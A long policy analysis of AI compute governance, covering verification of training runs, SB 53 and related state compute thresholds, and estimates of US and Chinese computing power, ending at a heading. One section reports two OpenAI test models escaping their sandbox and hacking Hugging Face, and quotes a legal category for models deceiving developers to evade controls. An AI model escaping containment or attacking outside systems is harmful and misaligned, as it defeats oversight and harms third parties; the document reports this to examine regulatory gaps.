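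Nobody has built the system Shavit proposed. Shavit acknowledged that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features and the software couldn't reliably distinguish AI training from other work, so some chips would have to be exempt. Inspectors would also need a dependable way to spot a false transcript.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Engineers have since tested parts of this idea. Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so they look for ways to repeat only a small part of it. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the developer record quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training, and then check a few segments by repeating them. Each extra check raises the chance of catching a false record. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method added little work for the developer. DeepSeek-V3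 has more than 300 times as many parameters as the largest model tested.

Repeating a segment rarely gives exactly the same results, because fast training software doesn't always add numbers in the same order. *OVIG* (2026) therefore compares the adjustments made during training and allows for small differences. Mathematical proofs of training would avoid repetition, but according to the paper they still require too much computation for large models.

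Progress on the chips has been slower. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant operation counter, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Even if they had started in April 2026, when Ansari was writing, the counters would not be widespread enough until late 2031 at the earliest. H100s already have counters, but they were designed to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent. They are probably good enough for a domestic regulator dealing with companies that mostly cooperate.

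Baker and colleagues doubt that inspectors from a rival country could trust security features inside the chips at all. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such features in 2024. Baker and colleagues favour separate devices that both sides can examine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one such device, which hashes and timestamps all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Until then the inspector keeps only hashes, so the method reveals little confidential information, but it applies only to data centres the inspector already knows about.

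An electrical sensor reveals even less about the model. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped one to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, ran a small, already trained model or trained a small model. A detection program learned only from recordings of the permitted work and looked for anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training and caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. Kimpson reports that programs in two earlier 2026 studies, which learned from examples of training instead, were 97% to 98% accurate overall but caught as little as 43% of one kind of disguised training.

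The inspector must know what the chip was doing during the original recording. When Kimpson left a permitted job out of the recording, the alarm usually went off almost constantly, which is easy to notice. When the recording included training, the program could miss later training without any sign of a fault. Running a known training job to see whether the alarm goes off exposes some faulty recordings, but not all.

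The sensor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so an inspector could ignore alarms unless many chips triggered them together. Nobody has yet tested this on a cluster. Baker and colleagues expect that precise accounting might need a sensor for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but would have a wider margin of error.

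## California's threshold and the capable models below it

Developers need not report models trained with less compute than the threshold, so inspectors who could confirm every declared training run might still learn nothing about some of a developer's best models. California had two such cases in 2026. The state's AI safety law didn't cover a break-in by experimental OpenAI models, and in December Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were below the law's compute threshold.

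### Who has to report under SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer can't lower it by renaming the last stage of training.

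A developer that has trained such a model, or has started to, must publish basic facts about each new frontier model on release, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Only these large developers face fines, of up to $1 million per violation.

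A company with even one model above 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. But release reports and incident reports cover only its frontier models, so a company with one model above the threshold and five below it reports only on the one above.

The definition is awkward for companies that modify other people's models. Read literally, it counts the original training compute as well as the compute used for the modification. If a small company adds 10²² operations to an open model that someone else trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶, the total is above the threshold, and the result counts as the small company's own frontier model. The EU avoids this by ignoring modifications that use less than a third of the original compute.

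### New York and Illinois

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour, $5 million pays for 2.5 million H100-hours, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation, so the bill would have covered some distilled models that used less than a twentieth of the threshold's compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test.

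Illinois enacted a law in mid-2026 based on the other two, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The three laws' definitions are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but Illinois also requires large developers to pay for an independent audit. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the foundation of a national standard.

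John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument for the duties but not for the compute figure, which is itself a prescriptive rule and determines who has to be transparent. The figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and was almost two years old when California adopted it.

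### The Hugging Face break-in

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, an isolated test environment. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident triggered no duty under SB 53 and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. The state said the hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

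"Reporting threshold" could refer to the compute figure or to the definition of an incident, but the best evidence is for the compute figure. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the incident outside the rules. His post credits this to California's own review. McCandlish was arguing for a lower threshold at the time, so the example suited Anthropic's case, but it seems unlikely that he would invent such a claim about a state government.

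The definition of an incident would probably have excluded the hack anyway. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, with the same result
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
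- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

News reports of the hack don't mention injuries or damage on anything like this scale. The last category might fit, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, and the state would have had to find a higher risk of catastrophe. So the law's compute figure and its incident definition both seem to have excluded the hack. The first conclusion is based on McCandlish's account of the state's review, and the second only on the law's wording.

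OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These amendments would fix the definition of an incident, but none would lower the compute threshold. If the two models had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the same break-in could go unreported under the amended law.

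Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill defined safety incidents more broadly, including a model acting on its own in ways that raised the risk of serious harm. But it used the same 10²⁶ figure for new models and added a minimum cost of $100 million. It would have covered the OpenAI models only if they had exceeded those figures or if OpenAI had made them by extensively fine-tuning a model that did.

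Critics of SB 1047 had warned that a fixed threshold would miss smaller models with worrying capabilities and efficient training methods, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Newsom's veto message made a similar point about small, specialised models. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold figure.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. Many had used considerably less, and some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

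backslashN (2026) points out in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. SB 53 also counts those stages, so the models are below the threshold as the law measures it.

Anthropic said "most", so some of its models may be above the threshold. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, commented that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ operations, and guessed that several versions of the smaller Opus had used less. If even one Claude model is above the threshold, Anthropic is a frontier developer and must have a safety framework, but it wouldn't have to file release or incident reports for the models below it.

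The company had expected its models to exceed the threshold. In early 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Willison (2025) quotes this from an update Mollick added to an article. Forecasts of how many models would cross the threshold were probably too high if they relied on outside estimates. These may include Kumar and Manning's forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028.

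### How models became more capable below 10²⁶

Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Researchers disagree about how quickly algorithms improve. By some older estimates, the gains are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year.

A newer estimate, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. The paper puts the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models from different times even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks.

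*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives a far higher figure for how quickly developers learn to match an existing model with less compute. A commenter objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3, for which xAI is widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could easily match such a model with less. The objection seems right for estimating progress at the frontier, but the speed of catching up also matters to regulators because it determines how soon a dangerous ability becomes available to developers below the threshold.

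| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed a year later to match a 10²⁶ model | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 30 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |

The executive order introduced the 10²⁶ figure just over three years ago, in October 2023. Even at the slowest of these rates, developers could now match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations at that time using about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. At the middle rate, they would need about 4 × 10²³. These are rough extrapolations, since nobody knows whether a rate measured on some models holds over a 250-fold reduction in compute.

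Reinforcement learning has also weakened the link between compute and capability. SB 53 counts the compute used for it, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more capability than one used for training on more text. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the top score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which the research group METR measures, also began to grow faster later in 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the spread of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems. The timing suggests that this training contributed to the acceleration, but doesn't show how much.

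SB 53 doesn't count the computation a model uses while it works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and usually caps how much computation they may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents could solve harder tasks when the cap was raised. Earlier AISI results had suggested that tests with modest caps understate models' hacking abilities. To judge what a model can do, a regulator therefore has to consider how much its users can afford to spend on running it, which may change long after training ends.

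### An efficient run and a false report

Anthropic did not game SB 53 by training below the threshold. A developer that uses better methods to train a leading model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations has an accurate total. It would break the law if it performed 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations but left out the reinforcement learning and claimed a total of 9 × 10²⁵.

California would not learn about either model, but the remedies are different. Clear definitions, good records and inspections would expose the false total, but they would not help with the efficient run, whose total is correct and below the threshold. To learn about that model, the state would have to lower the threshold or add another test.

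### Anthropic's proposal of 10²⁵

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10²⁶ a starting point. In June 2026, IT之家 reports, it proposed 10²⁵ for large developers' models, which is the figure the EU uses. The proposal is part of a wider policy framework that would also let governments block dangerous releases (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive argues that transparency laws had seemed the only option while AI's effects were still hard to see, but were no longer enough (Amodei, 2026).

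In October, a draft federal bill based on the framework leaked. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, he added that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that some frontier models used less than ten times the threshold amount, and possibly did not exceed it.

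Sacks has a stronger point about cost. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or about $14 million at $2 an hour, which many startups can afford. Whether the proposal would cover them depends on how it combines compute with company size. 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026) gives the test as 10²⁵ operations *or* AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion. McCandlish's reference to the models of large developers, however, suggests a company would have to meet both the compute and size tests.

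The next table applies each reading to five made-up companies that have each trained only one model. The large companies have $2 billion in AI revenue, and the startups have $50 million and modest research budgets.

| Company | Training compute, in FLOP | SB 53 | Compute *and* size | Compute *or* size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, efficient model | 4 × 10²⁵ | No duties | Covered | Covered |
| Large, bigger model | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | All duties | Covered | Covered |
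| Startup, bigger model | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Some duties | Not covered | Covered |
| Startup, mid-sized model | 2 × 10²⁵ | No duties | Not covered | Covered |
| Large, small model only | 10²³ | No duties | Not covered | Covered |

If both tests apply, Sacks's startups are exempt until they grow. But if a federal law with this test replaced the state laws, the startup with the bigger model would go from having some duties under SB 53 to having none. The draft bill would override the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

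Hashim mainly objects that the bill is too weak, because outside evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. In a reply quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft only put the company's published ideas into legislative language and left out some of what the company wants. The bill's lower threshold would cover more models, but many safety advocates consider the accompanying duties inadequate.

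McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁵ might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between that figure and California's threshold. This is a guess, since Anthropic can't see its rivals' training data, but a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to propose a threshold that covers more of its own models.

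A lower threshold would also make undeclared runs easier to hide. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, while one of 10²⁵ needs about 3,200. backslashN raises this concern about international agreements. Some proposals assume that governments can monitor every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and can therefore let researchers publish better algorithms without much risk. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, governments would have to monitor many more clusters.

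### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defended training compute only as a first filter that is easy to apply. False alarms are tolerable in such a filter because a regulator can examine a harmless model and clear it. Missed models are more serious because if a developer never has to report a capable model, nobody in government has a reason to examine it. Heim and Koessler expected regulators to adjust the threshold as algorithms improved, but California hasn't yet done so.

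Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and was changing too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold in a law to reduce risk. Hooker pointed out, for example, that Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, far outperformed Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters from 2023. Hooker preferred thresholds that move with the distribution of new models, combined with direct measures of risk.

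The example is weaker evidence for Hooker's position than the models' sizes suggest. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as Meta's model, but training it took only five times as much compute. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the usual formula Meta's model took 7.2 × 10²³ operations and Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴. Meta's model was still better, but the 2026 Claude models are much stronger evidence because they include some of the best in the world.

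Much of the disagreement depends on what a threshold is for. A threshold meant to track the few most advanced models should rise as leading developers use more compute, which is why Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its figure to 10²⁶. One meant to identify every model with a certain dangerous ability, such as finding serious software flaws, should fall as training gets more efficient. No single figure can do both, and SB 53 keeps the 2023 figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

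A compute threshold still seems useful for sparing thousands of small developers from paperwork, as long as someone keeps the figure up to date, because a developer below 10²³ operations is very unlikely to have a frontier model. But falling below the threshold is a poor reason to conclude that a leading company's model is safe to ignore. McCandlish reaches a similar conclusion and wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

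### Thresholds on the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies instead of measuring each model's compute, and suggests spending on AI research as one possible trigger. Annual spending is easy to estimate from existing company accounts, and efficient training methods don't lower it much, because a company that saves compute on one run usually uses it on another. The rules would then apply to all of a covered company's models, including the Claude models below 10²⁶. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits a measure of a company's total spending better than a measure of one run.

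SB 53 already uses company size, but only to narrow the group of companies that pass its compute threshold. A company with $10 billion in revenue and no model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under it.

Company measures have weaknesses too. A well-funded laboratory may have almost no revenue when it trains its first strong model. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grows from $100 million to $2 billion in 2026 doesn't become a large developer until 2027. A test based on research spending would catch such companies sooner, but accountants have some freedom in deciding what counts as AI research. A company could also move its research into a separate firm, which is why California adds the revenue of affiliates. A university or small company that trained one dangerous model would escape a size test, though a compute test might catch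 it.

These choices are still open in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists which companies the law should cover among the decisions that will shape it for years. A reasonable design would cover every model from companies above a certain research budget and keep a compute threshold for everyone else.

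### Do developers stay just below the threshold?

Chip makers have designed products to fall just below regulatory limits. Nvidia, for example, designed the H20 with a total processing performance 1.3% below an American limit. AI developers could do the same with California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by stopping a training run at 9.8 × 10²⁵, but there seems to be no public evidence that any of them has. Anthropic's models don't fit this pattern, since many used considerably less than 10²⁶.

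Under California's current law, developers have little reason to limit training to stay below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size costs about $140 million in rented chips. A company willing to spend that much on a better model is unlikely to cut training short to avoid publishing some documents, when the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. It has more reason to understate the reported total, which doesn't make the model worse. If crossing the threshold allowed a government to block a release, as Anthropic has proposed, a company could save far more by delaying or shrinking a run.

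The lack of evidence of gaming is not very reassuring, because hardly anyone could have detected it. Economists detect gaming in tax data by looking for unusually many people just below a threshold and unusually few just above it. Most AI developers keep their training compute secret, and those below 10²⁶ file nothing with California, so the state could notice a gap above the threshold but not a cluster below it. With only a handful of models above the threshold each year, even the gap could be chance. The EU is in a better position because it requires providers of smaller general-purpose models to document their training compute and can ask to see the records.

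## Counting a country's AI computing power

A government can require companies to report their training runs but can't make another country disclose its computing power, so analysts have to estimate national totals from what owners, chip makers and ministries choose to publish. Depending on the method, estimates of US computing power range from about two to about nine times China's.

### Five kinds of tally

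**TOP500 shares** are the oldest kind of estimate. Analysts count each country's systems on the list or add up their Linpack speeds, which are measured at 64-bit precision. Coverage depends on which owners submit results.

**Databases of AI clusters** count the machines that developers use for AI. Epoch AI maintains the best-known public one, which Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues built for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched the web in 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025, used a language model to pick out possible systems from more than 20,000 pages, and checked each one by hand. A system qualified if it had AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time. They measured dense peak speed, mainly at 16-bit precision, and estimate that they found 10% to 20% of the world's capacity.

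**Totals built from chip sales** cover far more, because chip makers report their sales even when buyers don't disclose their purchases. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, measured by peak performance. It doesn't break the total down by country.

**Surveys of public cloud regions**, such as those by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, record where cloud companies offer AI chips for rent and who operates the sites. They count regions, so the choice of numerical precision doesn't affect the result. They are useful for finding countries that have no AI chips for rent or that depend on a foreign supplier. But a region with 500 chips counts the same as one with 50,000, and private clusters such as xAI's Colossus aren't counted.

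At the end of June, China had 2,185 exaflop/s of "intelligent computing" capacity, the government's term for capacity aimed at AI, according to its industry ministry (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, 2026). The US has no equivalent official figure, and the Commerce Department never finished a rule that would have required owners to report large clusters.

The table compares the two countries wherever a method gives a quantity for at least one of them.

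| Method and date | United States | China | US figure ÷ Chinese figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 systems, November 2026 | 163 | 18 | 9.1 |
| TOP500 machines above one exaflop/s, combined Linpack speed, November 2026 | 4.17 exaflop/s | 2.20 exaflop/s | 1.9 |
| AI cluster database, 16-bit peak, March 2025 | 910 exaflop/s | 190 exaflop/s | 4.8 |
| AI cluster database, H100-equivalents, March 2025 | 850,000 | 110,000 | 7.7 |
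| Share of world AI compute by owner, late 2025 | At least 71% | At most 29% | At least 2.4 |
| Official total, June 2026 | None | 2,185 exaflop/s | – |

The ownership row uses Epoch AI's estimate for five American cloud companies, which Открытые системы also reported. That leaves 29% for all other owners, including every Chinese owner.

Figures from different rows can't be compared directly. China's official figure of 2,185 exaflop/s is 15 months newer than the database's figure of 910 for the US. It is also meant to cover the whole country, while the database includes at most a fifth of capacity. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that China has more than twice as much computing power as the US.

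### One database, two ratios

The two database rows describe the same machines, yet the American lead is much larger in H100-equivalents than in 16-bit speed. (*Trends in AI Supercomputers* also calls the American total "almost 9 times larger" than China's, which matches neither row.)

To calculate H100-equivalents, Pilz and colleagues took each system's speed at the lowest precision its chips support, down to 8 bits, and divided it by the H100's 8-bit speed. A system with only a 16-bit figure therefore counts for half as much as one with the same 16-bit speed that runs twice as fast at 8 bits. Judging by the published totals, systems with a doubled 8-bit speed made up roughly 85% of American 16-bit performance but about 15% of Chinese 16-bit performance. Some of the Chinese chips probably lack fast 8-bit arithmetic, but Chinese announcements also often leave out the type of chip or the precision,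 so incomplete information may have widened the gap.

Coverage affects the ratio even more. If the researchers had found 10% of American capacity and 20% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio in 16-bit speed would be 9.6 instead of 4.8. With the percentages reversed, it would be 2.4. They checked their Chinese coverage against 16-bit totals from the market research firm IDC, which put China at 725 exaflop/s at the end of 2024. The database had 146, or 20%. They found no comparable total for the US, so they relied on chip production and company reports. IDC isn't a disinterested source, since it published its 2026 report on Chinese computing power with Inspur, which sells servers, according to China Daily's *Nation's AI rise seen boosting intelligent computing power* (2026).

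A single omission can also change the result. Colossus alone had a 16-bit peak of about 200 exaflop/s in March 2025, slightly more than all the Chinese systems in the database together. If xAI had kept it secret, the American share would have been 70% instead of 75%, and China's 19% instead of 15%. China's total includes none of the roughly one million H20 chips that Nvidia is thought to have sold there, which would have added about 148 exaflop/s and raised it by more than three quarters. The researchers knew of 30,000 that DeepSeek probably owned, but left them out because they weren't sure the chips were in one place. The database also includes less than 4% of Google's own AI chips, so it undercounts both countries.

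Other researchers can't easily check the Chinese entries because Pilz and colleagues withheld their search method and the systems' identities. They did so as a sensible precaution, because Chinese websites named in earlier public reports had disappeared or started serving malware.

### What does 2,185 exaflop/s mean?

News reports of China's official total don't give the arithmetic precision it refers to. By the specifications used earlier, the total equals 2.2 million H100s if it refers to dense 16-bit arithmetic, 1.1 million if dense 8-bit, and about 550,000 if sparse 8-bit.

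The 16-bit reading seems the most likely. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the total had grown 177% in a year, which implies that it was about 789 exaflop/s in June 2025. That fits well with IDC's 16-bit figure of 725 exaflop/s six months earlier.

The growth since then has been uneven. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives a total of 1,590 exaflop/s for the end of 2025, from the National Data Administration. On these figures, capacity doubled in the second half of 2025 and then grew by 37% in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies may have installed a great many chips that autumn, or the jump could partly reflect differences in counting. The figures come from two agencies, which may not count the same facilities, and the ministry has been extending its monitoring to the whole country, which can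 add existing data centres to the total.

If China's official figure of 1,590 exaflop/s is for 16-bit computation, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, or 8% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by that date. If the figure is for 8-bit computation, China's share would be 4%. The share would be 13% at 16 bits if only 12 million of the H100-equivalents sold worldwide were running. All three estimates are below the database's 15%.

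China has also set a target of 9,800 exaflop/s by the end of 2030. A target like this needs a fixed precision. If officials switched from 16-bit to 4-bit speeds, and every chip ran four times as fast at 4 bits, the current 2,185 exaflop/s would become 8,740, or 89% of the target, with no new chips. The real effect would be smaller because many of the installed chips don't support 4-bit arithmetic, and there is no sign that anyone plans to make this switch. But local governments and data-centre operators now have a national target to contribute to, and the easiest way to raise their reported contribution is to quote each chip's highest speed.

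### Announced, installed, powered and used

The largest figures are usually for computing power that doesn't exist yet. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* counted 830,000 H100s and H200s in confirmed, running systems. Including planned systems would have added another 920,000 H100s, more than doubling the total. According to China Daily, China Mobile's AI data centres have a "contracted scale" of more than 7 gigawatts, which may include capacity that isn't running yet. That is almost four times the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

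Chips also take time to install after they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The gap between chips sold and chips running is large because the world's stock roughly tripled that year. When the stock grows this fast, a large share of the chips sold are still in warehouses or unfinished buildings.

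Electrical power gives another estimate. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by assuming a mix of older and newer chips. If they had all been H100s, the number would have been much lower. Each H100 draws about 700 watts. Pilz and colleagues roughly double that for the rest of the server and the network, then add 10% for cooling and power conversion:

1.9 billion watts ÷ (700 × 2.03 × 1.10) ≈ 1.2 million H100s

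A power figure is therefore useful only if something is known about the chips. China's National Data Administration also reports 13.73 million "standard racks" of computing equipment, but this count is even less informative because a rack can hold almost any equipment.

Use is the hardest stage to measure. China's industry ministry gives a utilisation rate of 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide. This may be the share of equipment that customers have rented or switched on. It is almost certainly not a share of peak speed, which is usually 20% to 60% in AI training. Under the ministry's measure, a rented chip that spends half its time waiting for data could count as fully used.

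### Idle data centres and smuggled chips

The ministry's rate suggests that more than a quarter of Chinese computing capacity is idle. But it covers ordinary data centres as well as AI ones, so nobody can use it to work out how many AI chips are unused.

Officials seem to regard unused capacity as a problem. China Daily reports that He Baohong, chief engineer of a state research institute for telecommunications, told a conference in September 2026 that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether companies can find and use them. The government has been connecting data centres to a national platform that can direct work to spare machines. By the end of 2025 the platform could schedule 110 exaflop/s, about 7% of the official total, according to Global Times. The other 93% wasn't necessarily idle, since many owners run their own work and have no reason to offer their chips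 to others.

Smuggled chips could be missing from a tally or counted in the wrong country's total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. If they were all H100s, 100,000 of them would have a combined 16-bit peak of 99 exaflop/s, half the Chinese capacity in the database but only 14% of IDC's total for that year.

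A count based on sales would place such a chip in the first buyer's country, perhaps Singapore or Malaysia. A database built from public announcements would probably miss it, because the owner has a strong reason not to disclose it. China's official total might include it, if the data centre reported its computing speed without naming its chips. Adding several countries' totals could therefore count the same chip twice or not at all, depending on the methods used.

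### Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

Suppose an American cloud company has 50,000 H100s in Malaysia and rents 30,000 to an American developer and 20,000 to a Chinese one. Counting by location assigns all 50,000 to Malaysia, counting by ownership assigns them all to the US, and counting by use assigns 30,000 to the US and 20,000 to China. The right count depends on the question. Malaysia's electricity planners need the count by location, while an American official who wants to know whether export rules work needs the count by use.

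The database assigns chips to countries by where they are, and the 71% estimate by who owns them. The two US shares, 75% and 71%, are similar partly by coincidence. The ownership figure leaves out all American owners except five cloud companies but includes those companies' data centres abroad.

Nobody publishes a good tally by use. Epoch AI has tried to estimate use for individual developers, and its results differ greatly from tallies by ownership. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented in total, but needed many of them to choose posts and advertisements. Anthropic has since agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That deal doesn't affect a national tally, because both companies are American. If the tenant had been French, a count by use would have credited that computing power to France, even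 though the chips hadn't moved.

A national total also includes computing power that the government may not be able to use. Companies owned about 80% of the performance in the database in 2025, up from less than 40% in 2019. The largest known public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of Colossus's performance.

### China leaves the TOP500

In November 2019, China had the most systems on the TOP500, though owners there were already holding back very large machines. In late 2021, The Next Platform reported that China had two exascale systems with different home-grown processors. Both had passed one exaflop/s on Linpack in March 2021, more than a year before an American machine did so on the TOP500. Neither Chinese system appeared on the list, but researchers described work on them in papers they submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize.

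China gave no official reason. The US had repeatedly put Chinese supercomputer makers and centres on its trade blacklist after they announced new machines, and it added more in April 2021, a month after the Linpack runs. A Chinese scientist involved in the project blamed "trade frictions". Some people The Next Platform spoke to pointed instead to the American machine Frontier, which was due soon and might have left China in first place for only a few months.

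In *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, Chik quotes Jack Dongarra as saying in 2022 that the machines missing from the list "alter the historical information that the list conveys". Dongarra knew the systems existed because researchers had published papers about using them, but "nothing has been officially submitted". China still had more systems on the list than any other country, but web companies' clusters inflated that count, so it overstated China's position in supercomputing. The ranking of leading machines understated China's position because it omitted the new supercomputers.

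Accounts differ on when China withdrew. Balci dates China's last new system to 2016, insideHPC says the country stopped taking part in 2017, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* says 2022. Chinese service providers were still submitting clusters in 2021, so the first two dates can't be right for all systems, though they are more accurate for the largest machines.

China's own Top 100 list doesn't fill the gap in the TOP500. The 2023 edition had no exascale machine, and 72% of its systems were anonymous, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*. The top system, owned by an unnamed "server provider", scored 488 petaflop/s on Linpack, enough to rank fourth in the world, but its owner hadn't submitted it to the TOP500. The same machine led a later edition, which had only two new entries. insideHPC reports that China was widely believed to have at least three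 exascale systems running by then.

### LineShine appears

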